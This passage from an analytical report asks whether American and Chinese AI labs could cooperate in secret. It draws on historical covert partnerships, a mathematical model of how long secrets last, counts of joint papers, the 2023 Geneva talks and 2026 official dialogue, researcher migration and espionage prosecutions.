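Kissinger told few people about the nuclear cooperation with France. State Department officials had no part in the 1972 talks with the French defense minister, Michel Debré, and did not notice his successor's two secret visits in 1973. The United States kept the British informed about the nuclear safety talks, despite agreeing with France that neither side would tell anyone else. When reporters speculated in 1972 that Debré had discussed nuclear cooperation, he denied it. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais argues in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear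 Cooperation* that each government had a public position to protect: the United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons, and France prided itself on having built its own.

The secret came out through the research of Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton. He conducted more than 100 interviews over two years with politicians, civil servants and others involved in the program, according to Stars and Stripes' *Nuke dealings go way back, DoD confirms* (1989). He published his findings in the magazine Foreign Policy in May 1989.

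The US government confirmed the cooperation on the day the article appeared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. The government denied Ullman's charge that the help had almost certainly broken US law and objected to the word "covert" because both governments knew about the work. France also confirmed the help but insisted that its nuclear force was independent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989).

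Ullman's account was broadly right but incomplete. His sources dated the program's start to 1973, about three years too late, and historians learned of the 1970 decision only when the American files opened. The French files remain closed. Tertrais writes that the missile help apparently went only one way, while the nuclear work became more mutual, mostly long after 1975. The program in its early years was therefore closer to undisclosed technical help than to a joint project.

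### Listening posts in Xinjiang

The United States tracked Soviet missile tests from listening posts in northern Iran until it lost the posts in the 1979 revolution. It needed replacements, partly to check whether the Soviet Union was keeping to arms control limits. China had territory near the Soviet test ranges and regarded the Soviet Union as its main military threat.

The two governments set up stations at Qitai and Korla in Xinjiang. The CIA supplied the equipment, Chinese technicians ran it, and both countries received the data. The arrangement stayed secret for about a year, until American news organizations reported it in June 1981, citing US officials. As in the German case, the work continued after the disclosure.

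Of the three cases, this one involves the most relevant parties, and it shows that Washington and Beijing can agree to share sensitive technology and keep the arrangement secret. It is a weaker guide to what private AI labs might do, because the stations were a government intelligence operation and the two countries were exchanging equipment and territory for data rather than developing a new technology together.

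### How long can a group keep a secret?

These cases cannot show how often secret partnerships stay secret, because historians can only study the ones they know about. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) tries to estimate this with a mathematical model, mainly to test claims of enormous hoaxes, such as faked moon landings.

Suppose that N people know a secret, and that each has the same chance, p, of revealing it in any year, whether on purpose or by accident. The chance that nobody reveals it in a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a steady yearly rate of leaks, which gives the chance of exposure by year t:

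chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here exp is the exponential function. To estimate p, Grimes used three exposed scandals and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Scandal | People, at most | Years until exposure | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US internet surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 0.000004 |
| The Tuskegee study, which denied syphilis patients penicillin | 6,700 | 25 | 0.000004 |
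| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes used the lowest value in order to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. Using the FBI value instead changes the results enormously.

| People who know | Chance of exposure in 10 years, p = 0.000004 | Chance of exposure in 10 years, p = 0.000245 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 32% | Over 99.9% |

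The formula works only if the number of people who know the secret stays the same. Grimes also applied it to shrinking groups, such as conspirators who die off, and his results showed the chance that the secret had already come out falling over time. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that this was impossible, since a secret that has come out can't become secret again.

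In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) fixed the error by adding up the leak rate over the whole period instead of using only the rate at the end. The results for groups of constant size did not change. The corrected method also works for an AI project that grows. If 100 people know about the project for two years and 1,000 know for the next three, the chance of exposure over the five years is about 1% with the low value of p and about 50% with the high one.

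Three scandals are too few to support a general value of p, as Martin Robbins objected in the discussion that nmrqip had started. Chris Bauch, the journal's handling editor, answered that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That defense is reasonable for a hoax involving hundreds of thousands of people, since the model predicts failure even with a low p. It helps much less with a project of a few hundred people, where the choice of p determines whether the model predicts exposure.

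The estimates of p could also be too high or too low. Grimes acknowledges that using only exposed conspiracies could make p too high, because the best-kept secrets never enter the sample. But he counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency as knowing about PRISM, which makes p too low. If only 1,000 people knew, the same calculation would give a p about 30 times higher.

The model also assumes that people leak independently. In practice, people who share a secret often have the same loyalties and face the same punishments. If those pressures tend to make them all talk or all stay silent, the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives for the same average p.

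Grimes also leaves out detection by outsiders such as auditors, hackers and rival companies, so the real chance of exposure should be higher than his formula gives. But he assumes that any leak would end a conspiracy, whereas the German-Soviet partnership survived a newspaper exposé and the fall of a government.

### Would a modern AI lab find it harder?

AI researchers change jobs often, which makes exposure more likely. Someone who leaves a project still knows about it, so the number of people who could talk keeps growing. If a team of 200 replaces 50 people a year, 400 people will know the secret after four years. Former employees may also feel less loyal, although confidentiality agreements and company shares give them reasons to stay quiet.

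An engineer with access to messages or training logs could leak proof that a witness in the 1920s would have struggled to obtain, much as Edward Snowden, a single contractor, exposed PRISM. Hackers and courts could also obtain these files. But two labs could exchange code and weights without anyone traveling, so they would not need a base like Lipetsk, where hundreds of foreigners lived in a provincial city.

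Labs can also make a leak less likely by limiting who knows. Only people aware of the foreign partner count toward N in Grimes's model, and an engineer could work on a set of weights without knowing who had trained it. But executives, lawyers and finance staff would have to know about a large partnership.

A project that labs hid from both governments would be easier to expose than the historical ones. A company can fire or sue an employee who talks, but it cannot imprison a journalist the way Germany imprisoned Ossietzky. If the two governments sponsored the project, they could classify it and prosecute leakers. Official secrecy can last for nearly two decades, as it did in the French case.

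Outside scrutiny is probably greater now. Reporters, politicians and competing labs all have reasons to publicize a secret US-Chinese project, and large computing sites are hard to hide. But an intelligence agency that discovered such a project might tell nobody, just as the British government kept quiet about the French program.

The historical partners also had stronger reasons to work together. Germany and the Soviet Union both wanted to overturn the postwar order, and the other two partnerships were directed against the Soviet Union. American and Chinese labs have no comparable common enemy, so they are less likely to start a secret partnership, and the people in one would have less reason to keep it secret.

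## How much do American and Chinese AI researchers work together, openly and in private?

Most of the known cooperation between American and Chinese AI researchers consists of jointly published papers. These make up a small share of AI research, and that share has fallen since about 2019. Private contact is harder to measure. The best-known example is a pair of closed meetings in Geneva in 2023 about the dangers of AI. The official talks in 2026 have also dealt with those dangers.

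### Joint papers at the main conference

For WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, Will Knight counted the papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most prestigious AI research conferences. In December 2025, 141 of 5,290 papers qualified, or 2.7%, compared with 134 of 4,497, or 3.0%, a year earlier. Knight called the level fairly constant, which is reasonable, since a difference that small could easily be chance.

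Knight wrote a script to download all the papers, then had Codex, an OpenAI coding model, write another to search each paper's author field for American and Chinese institutions. He checked as many of the results as he could by hand, because he had found that such models sometimes make "surprisingly stupid mistakes."

Even a perfect count of papers with authors in both countries would give only a rough measure of cooperation. A single professor with posts in both Boston and Beijing can make a paper look like a joint project. A paper with twenty authors, only one of them at a Chinese institution, counts as much as one that two teams wrote together. A Chinese student at Stanford counts as American, even if they often talk to old classmates in China.

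Company names can also hide collaboration between the two countries. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has offices in San Jose and Seattle, according to KrASIA. A researcher there could work with a colleague in China, and both could list the same employer.

Conference papers also reveal much more about universities than about the companies that build frontier models, which keep many of their methods secret. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. The researchers found that collaboration with industry had shrunk in machine learning, the subfield that includes NeurIPS. A count of joint papers could therefore stay level for years while companies began or ended private partnerships.

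Knight also looked at how researchers in one country use technology from the other. Among the papers with authors at Chinese institutions, 292 featured the transformer, a network design that Google researchers invented, and 106 of these used Meta's Llama models. Alibaba's Qwen models appeared in 63 papers with American authors. The transformer figure looks low for a design that underlies nearly all modern language models, so the search probably missed many cases. Researchers can build on published work without any contact with its authors.

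### Growth until 2019, then a smaller share

An older analysis by the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks scientific publications, found that the United States and China were each other's largest partners in AI research by a wide margin. Their joint output was still growing, but by only 3%, well below the rate of earlier years, even though the field as a whole was growing fast.

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analyzed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years. She told The Wire China (2026) that US-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019, and that research networks are now forming separate clusters around China and the United States. Knight compared only two years, both well after the peak, so his figures don't contradict this.

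The share of joint papers can fall without partnerships ending. If Chinese researchers write many more papers among themselves, the share falls even when the number of joint papers holds steady. Chinese output has grown very fast. Authors based in China led 40% of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large scientific publisher, published in 2025, double the 2020 figure.

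But some partnerships have ended or never begun. American scientists blame visa restrictions and the legacy of the China Initiative, a US program against economic espionage that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. Ren Mengye of New York University, who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that he had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. The 141 joint papers at NeurIPS show that there were some, but they made up under 3% of the total, so a busy researcher might well not know of any. Ren also said people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university.

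On March 23, 2026, the NeurIPS organizers published a handbook that linked to a broad database of organizations under US sanctions. The rules appeared to ban researchers from dozens of Chinese entities, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Four days later the organizers withdrew the restriction and apologized, saying they had meant to use only a narrower list of drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

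Even after the apology, the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential professional body, kept to its decision not to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when it assesses scientists. Before the apology, it had also withdrawn travel funding and called for a boycott. One Chinese scientist who had helped run the conference's reviews told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit papers for fear of looking "politically incorrect."

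Pressure of this kind gives researchers a reason to hide their contacts. Two collaborators could keep exchanging ideas but leave one name off the paper, or they could stop working together. Either would reduce the number of joint papers, so the decline is not evidence that cooperation continues in secret.

In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found that joint work had more influence than work that either country did without the other. This gives researchers a motive to cooperate, openly or secretly, but the motive alone does not show that they do.

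American and Chinese researchers also still meet in person in large numbers, at conferences where nobody records their informal conversations. About 25,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2025, and KrASIA reported that ByteDance sponsored the event and ran a recruiting booth where staff spoke English and Chinese.

### American corporate labs in China

Some of the earliest ties came through American companies. Microsoft opened a research lab in Beijing in 1998, now called Microsoft Research Asia. A researcher who spoke to ChinaTalk about 25 years of Chinese AI development called Microsoft's arrival one of the first big interactions between the two countries in the field. In 2015 a team at the lab published ResNet, a design that made much deeper networks practical to train. Developers all over the world adopted it.

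A lab like this makes confidential work between the United States and China routine. Microsoft engineers in Beijing and Washington state can share unreleased code because they have the same employer, and the company has no more reason to announce this than any other internal project. This is not covert cooperation between an American and a Chinese lab, because only one company is involved. It could become that if the Beijing staff, with Microsoft's agreement, secretly shared the work with a Chinese developer.

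Such labs also make joint papers harder to count. When Microsoft's Beijing researchers write a paper with a Chinese university, one analyst may count it as a US-Chinese collaboration because Microsoft is American, while another may count it as purely Chinese because everyone involved lives in Beijing.

### The dispute over Zhejiang Lab and SAIRI

Some critics of joint research object mainly to the choice of partners. In December 2025 the consultancy Strategy Risks published "Shared Labs, Shared Harm," a report on two state-backed Chinese labs, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the research and summarized it in a press release, *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025). The two labs had written about 3,000 papers with researchers from all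 foreign countries since 2020, but SAIRI's papers with major American institutions number only in the dozens.

Strategy Risks argues that both labs are too close to China's security services for this to be harmless. Lu Jun, SAIRI's director since 2020, is a senior scientist at CETC, a state-owned company under US sanctions. CETC built the policing system that the authorities used for mass detention in Xinjiang. Zhejiang Lab works with six institutes of the Chinese military.

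SAIRI's papers acknowledge money from the US National Science Foundation 13 times, from the National Institutes of Health three times and from the Office of Naval Research once. The press release gives these examples of research with American universities:

| Research | American university | US funder named | Feared use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking many moving objects at once | Carnegie Mellon | National Science Foundation, Office of Naval Research | Monitoring protests, city policing |
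| Medical imaging | Stanford | National Institutes of Health | Identifying people on a large scale |
| Optical phase-shifting | MIT | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Military reconnaissance, biometric monitoring |
| AlphaTracker, which follows and identifies individuals | MIT, Johns Hopkins | None | Continuous monitoring of people in crowds |

The press release overstates the evidence in a heading that says American funding "Reached Chinese Surveillance Partners." Strategy Risks itself writes that Chinese labs rarely receive the grants directly and instead benefit "through co-authorship and knowledge transfer." A paper's acknowledgments normally list the grants of all its authors, so a mention of the National Science Foundation may mean only that it funded the American ones.

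The feared uses are also hypothetical. A method for tracking people through a crowd could help a surveillance system or help a self-driving car avoid pedestrians. Because the research is public, a police contractor could read it without meeting the researchers.

Critics rightly reply that co-authors learn things that never reach the published paper, such as which approaches failed and how to make the code work. An American university's name may also help a Chinese lab recruit staff and find other partners. How much this matters depends on whether the Chinese lab could have gained the same knowledge elsewhere. Finding that out would require a close look at individual projects.

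Defenders of open research usually argue that it benefits the whole field. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that Western researchers had invented the basic design of today's models, while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba had since changed other practices in the industry. He said it would be "a massive loss" if researchers stopped sharing ideas across borders. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who studies Chinese AI, told WIRED that the two countries' AI communities are "inextricably enmeshed" and that both gain from it. Both men were speaking about exchange in general, so someone could agree with them and still think that a lab with military partners is a bad choice of collaborator.

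Strategy Risks wants universities to check partners for human rights abuses and to disclose all their international partnerships. Disclosure would make it easier to find ties that have produced no papers. The known papers come from open cooperation, and their subjects, such as tracking and imaging, are not closely related to training a frontier model.

### The Geneva meetings of 2023

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian AI company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. The meetings became public in January 2024, when the Financial Times reported them, citing several people with knowledge of the talks. Many outlets repeated the Financial Times's report without independently confirming it, including Firstpost in *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024).

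The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. Asia Business Daily reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. It also reported that the Shaikh Group, a mediation organization that specializes in conflict regions such as the Middle East, led the talks. Google DeepMind received a briefing but sent nobody, according to DailyAI. The participants discussed the misuse of AI, its threats to society and ways to encourage investment in safety research. Il Sole 24 Ore described the talks as a secret diplomatic channel, but noted that governments knew about them.

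The meetings meet two of the three tests for covert cooperation, at least in part, because everyone had agreed to take part and nobody had told the public. They fail the other test because none of the accounts mentions an exchange of code, data or weights, or a plan to build anything together.

The guest list supports this reading, since three of China's largest AI developers were missing. It is not conclusive, because Tsinghua has close ties to the industry and the developer Z.ai grew out of a Tsinghua lab. A scientist could have passed on a useful hint over dinner, much as American and French weapons scientists may have done. But such an exchange between individuals would not show that their employers had agreed to do research together.

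The newspaper report came about six months after the first meeting. A joint training project would not necessarily become public that quickly. People can admit to attending talks on AI safety without much embarrassment, but people in a secret project might lose their jobs or face prosecution.

Diplomats call unofficial talks of this kind Track II diplomacy. The twelve rounds between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua are a less secretive example. In October 2026, Brookings held a discussion at which experts proposed practical ways for the two countries to talk about AI, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

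Track II talks provide an innocent explanation for much of the evidence that might otherwise look suspicious. Suppose a leaked calendar shows that an OpenAI researcher spent two days in a Swiss hotel with professors from Tsinghua. That would fit a policy meeting at least as well as a joint project, so it should barely change anyone's estimate of whether the labs are covertly cooperating. An agenda listing training methods or a shared code base would be much stronger evidence.

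### Official talks in 2026

The two governments are now discussing AI as well. Asia Times expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September. On September 20, just before the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he made the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan and excluded chip export controls from it.

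Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism during that round of talks. The dialogue was one item in a trade negotiation, whereas American officials had wanted a separate meeting on AI.

At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave the same month. But according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other.

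The two governments described the agreement differently in statements quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, and named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's State Council called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how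 this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Searches up to early December 2026 found no report that the dialogue's November session had taken place. Competition has continued. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said American labs needed to keep their lead.

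The official plan closest to technical cooperation concerns testing new models. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release." This could mean only comparing procedures. Exchanging the tests themselves would give the governments or labs something more valuable, because developers can also use a good test to train a model.

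## What does the movement of researchers between the two countries show?

Knowledge about training AI models also moves between the two countries when researchers change jobs. Researchers take what they remember with them, which requires no agreement between their old and new employers. Most of the leading Chinese-educated researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 are still there, but a growing share of their successors work in China. Both governments try to control this movement, and American prosecutors have had mixed success distinguishing it from theft.

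### Where leading researchers work

The longest-running count covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, the conference where Knight counted joint papers. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, began the series with the 2019 conference. The latest edition is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 people with papers at NeurIPS 2025 and treated the country of each person's first degree as their country of origin. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that researchers enter these career histories themselves on the site NeurIPS uses for submissions.

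| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Leading researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Leading researchers with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin researchers working in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

The 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample, so small differences between the years mean little. The 2025 sample leaves out people without a full career history, who may differ from the rest. Still, the shift toward China is probably too large for either problem to explain.

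The last row compares where people work, although the Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes it as a comparison of moves in opposite directions. It therefore misses returnees. A Chinese graduate who earns a doctorate at Stanford and then goes home counts as a Chinese-origin researcher in China, just like a classmate who never left.

Measuring how many researchers return to China requires following the same people over time. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers from the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and 6 were doctoral students or postdocs.

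CSET, a Georgetown University research center, found that nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years. The rate may be lower among people who are finishing their degrees now. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 30% of the AI researchers around him were returning to China, but that is one person's impression.

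The two sets of figures are compatible. People who had already built careers in the United States mostly stayed, while more of the younger researchers took jobs in China, many of them without ever having left the country. Ma and Yang attribute the change to jobs in China's booming AI industry and to tighter American visa rules.

### Who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, relies partly on people with American experience. A study by the Hoover Institution (2026) and Stanford's AI institute covers the 356 people named as authors on the company's seven main papers, up to its V4 model in April 2026. The study's researchers found career histories for 271 of them. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, while 80 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. Most of the 80 are now in China.

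Many of the American stays were short. The first version of Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, which covered five papers, found that 63% of the contributors with US ties had spent just one year in the United States.

The study cannot show how many Chinese researchers return from the United States in general, because it starts from a Chinese company's papers and so misses nearly everyone who stayed in America. It does show that DeepSeek had a public, ordinary source of American know-how in its own staff, as well as a large group of researchers who never needed such a source.

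Counts of NeurIPS papers may instead understate how much talent the United States employs. The Economist points out that leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive labs, while Chinese scientists often need conference papers to win promotion. Leaks and credits give a partial view of who works in the American labs. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of an article by Ma, cites a leaked list on which half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. It also cites The Economist's finding that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university.

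### Senior moves and what people carry in their heads

Some researchers who move are senior enough to change what a lab can do. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he was lead author of widely cited papers with prominent American researchers. In 2023 he returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist in 2025. After about 17 years at Google, Wu Yonghui left the same year to lead research at Seed, ByteDance's AI group.

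Researchers also move from China to the United States. He Kaiming, lead author of the ResNet paper, left Microsoft's Beijing lab for Facebook in 2016. He is now a professor at MIT and works for Google DeepMind.

Suppose an engineer works on reinforcement learning at an American lab for two years, then leaves for a Chinese lab. She takes no files, but she still knows roughly how long a model must train before it improves and which reward schemes models learn to exploit. Her new employer benefits from that knowledge even though her old one never agreed to help.

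Much of what researchers take with them when they move is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and find hard to write down. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, a researcher at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, as saying of tighter limits on movement, "What stops moving is the tacit layer." Papers and open-weight models would still cross the border under such limits.

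American law lets employees take their general skills to a new job but not their employer's trade secrets, and in most states the ban covers memorized secrets as well as copied ones. A company can search its logs for a downloaded file, but it can't easily show that a former employee chose a training method because of a secret they remembered.

When two labs' methods look alike, one explanation to check is that one lab may have hired an engineer from the other. A recent hire would explain the similarity about as well as a joint project would, and hires are far more common. Signs that the first lab still paid the engineer, or that the engineer kept sending it results with its approval, would point to cooperation.

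### American limits

In 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the US government links to China's military technology programs. The order, which exempts undergraduates, was still in force in November 2026, when Ma urged the government to repeal it, arguing that American progress in AI relies heavily on Chinese talent. The Trump administration has also proposed a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

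The main research-security rules for university scientists concern disclosure. Applicants for federal grants must list their foreign posts and funding, and a 2022 law bars members of "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from federal research awards. These rules don't cover a company's privately funded work, although telling a foreign colleague about controlled technology can count as an export under export rules.

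Enforcement has affected people who had not been accused of anything. Chinese researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices or those of friends or colleagues. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, argues that such policies overlook how much America has gained from Chinese students. The movement figures support part of this argument, since 87 of the 100 researchers stayed. But the figures don't show whether the other 13 took anything important with them, and those who returned included the founders of two companies.

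### Chinese limits

China began restricting researchers at private AI companies later, but its controls may now be stricter. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that travel controls started at DeepSeek in early 2026 and that top researchers at other companies have since had to hand their passports to their employers. On May 26, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing strategically important AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad.

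In late September, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report, says officials planned to add more people over time. The authorities had become more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought the Chinese company Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later ordered Meta to undo.

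These accounts all rest on Bloomberg's anonymous sources, so the many articles that repeat them add little evidence. Reuters could not immediately verify the May report (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*).

The published law is narrower. A State Council regulation that took effect on September 15 lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop a citizen from leaving if the person has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. It sets no maximum length for the ban. The authorities must normally give written reasons, but they may withhold them if giving them could affect national security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

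Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read the regulation as requiring an actual violation, so that officials may not ban someone merely because of their job or employer. They also say it creates no new system of exit approvals. If they are right, the approvals that Bloomberg described for staff and families depend on some other power or on informal pressure. 吳 (2026), however, presents the regulation as the legal basis for stricter controls in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said only actual cases would show outsiders how China uses its "wide remit", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

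Beijing's curbs on researchers' travel suggest that officials fear losing knowledge to American companies. This is evidence against a partnership that Beijing has approved, but it is weak, because a government could keep most researchers at home and send a chosen few abroad. The curbs would be a practical obstacle to a partnership that labs were hiding from Beijing, since key staff would need permission for every visit.

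### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centers. According to the Justice Department, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card that connects them.

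In March 2024 prosecutors charged him with four counts of stealing trade secrets. A new indictment in February 2025 raised the total to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. To prove theft, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took a trade secret to benefit someone other than its owner. To prove economic espionage, they must also show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an organization it controls.

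Much of the evidence concerned how Ding hid what he was doing. Prosecutors said he had pasted the material into the Notes application on his company laptop and converted the notes to PDF files before uploading them, which helped him avoid detection. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work there.

Ding had also hidden his other jobs. In 2022 he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and by 2023 he was running his own AI company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. For the espionage counts, prosecutors relied partly on his application to a Shanghai talent program, in which he wrote of helping China reach an international level of computing power. They also presented evidence that he meant to help two organizations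 controlled by the Chinese government.

His lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had made them available to thousands of employees. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco rejected that defense and convicted him on all 14 counts. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage.

The case involves concealment and a Chinese beneficiary, but it fails the test of consent because Google was the victim. It also shows why it is easier to prosecute someone for copying files than for using what they remember. If Ding had resigned in 2022 and rebuilt what he could from memory, Google would have had no uploads to find.

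### The China Initiative

The Justice Department started the China Initiative, its program against economic espionage, in November 2018. It never publicly defined what counted as a China Initiative case, so the journalists Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao built a database from court records and government announcements. They published it in MIT Technology Review in December 2021.

The database contained 77 cases and more than 150 defendants. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which also covers trade secret theft and which prosecutors later used against Ding. In many others, prosecutors accused academics of failing to disclose Chinese posts or money. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted.

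Some cases were still open, and some defendants were in China, out of reach of American courts, so that last figure does not mean that juries cleared the other three quarters. The department also changed its list, removing 39 defendants from its web page about the initiative after the journalists asked for comment.

Gang Chen's case became the best-known failure. Chen, a Chinese-born American citizen and mechanical engineer at MIT, studied how heat moves through materials. Federal agents arrested him in January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of hiding Chinese affiliations when he applied for an Energy Department grant and of failing to report a Chinese bank account. They also pointed to millions of dollars from a university in Shenzhen, but MIT said the money was part of an agreement between the two universities.

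Chen had not listed the affiliations on a form, but the form had not asked for them. Prosecutors learned from the Energy Department that its rules at the time had not required him to disclose them. They dropped all the charges in January 2022, saying they could no longer meet their burden of proof.

Some prosecutions did end in convictions. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation. A month later another jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese heritage, of lying to federal investigators about his part in a Chinese talent program and of hiding income from a university in Wuhan. Lieber's case shows that a prominent scientist can conceal paid ties to China for years, although prosecutors did not charge him with passing on secrets.

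The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then head of its national security division, said the program had created a harmful perception of bias, but that his review had found that genuine security concerns drove the cases. He promised to keep pursuing Chinese espionage under a broader strategy against hostile states.

The Justice Department defended such investigations by saying that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, so a focus on China followed the evidence. It also argued that funding agencies need honest disclosures to spot conflicts of interest and researchers who are paid twice for the same work.

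The first argument is weaker than it looks, because prosecutions also depend on whom investigators look at. An agency that mostly investigates people with ties to China will mostly find offenses that involve China. The second argument is sound even where no one has stolen anything.

### Why a good screen flags mostly innocent people

Even an unbiased search can flag mostly innocent people when hidden ties are rare. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 researchers hides a tie to a foreign lab, and that an automated screen of travel, payments and publications catches every one of them but also wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. These numbers are assumptions, since nobody knows the true ones.

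Among 100,000 researchers, 10 hide a tie. The screen flags all 10 and about 1,000 of the other 99,990, so about 99% of the people it flags are innocent.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows for the same 100,000 people.

| Assumptions | Flagged, hiding a tie | Flagged, innocent | Share of flagged people hiding a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hides a tie; 1% of innocent people flagged | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
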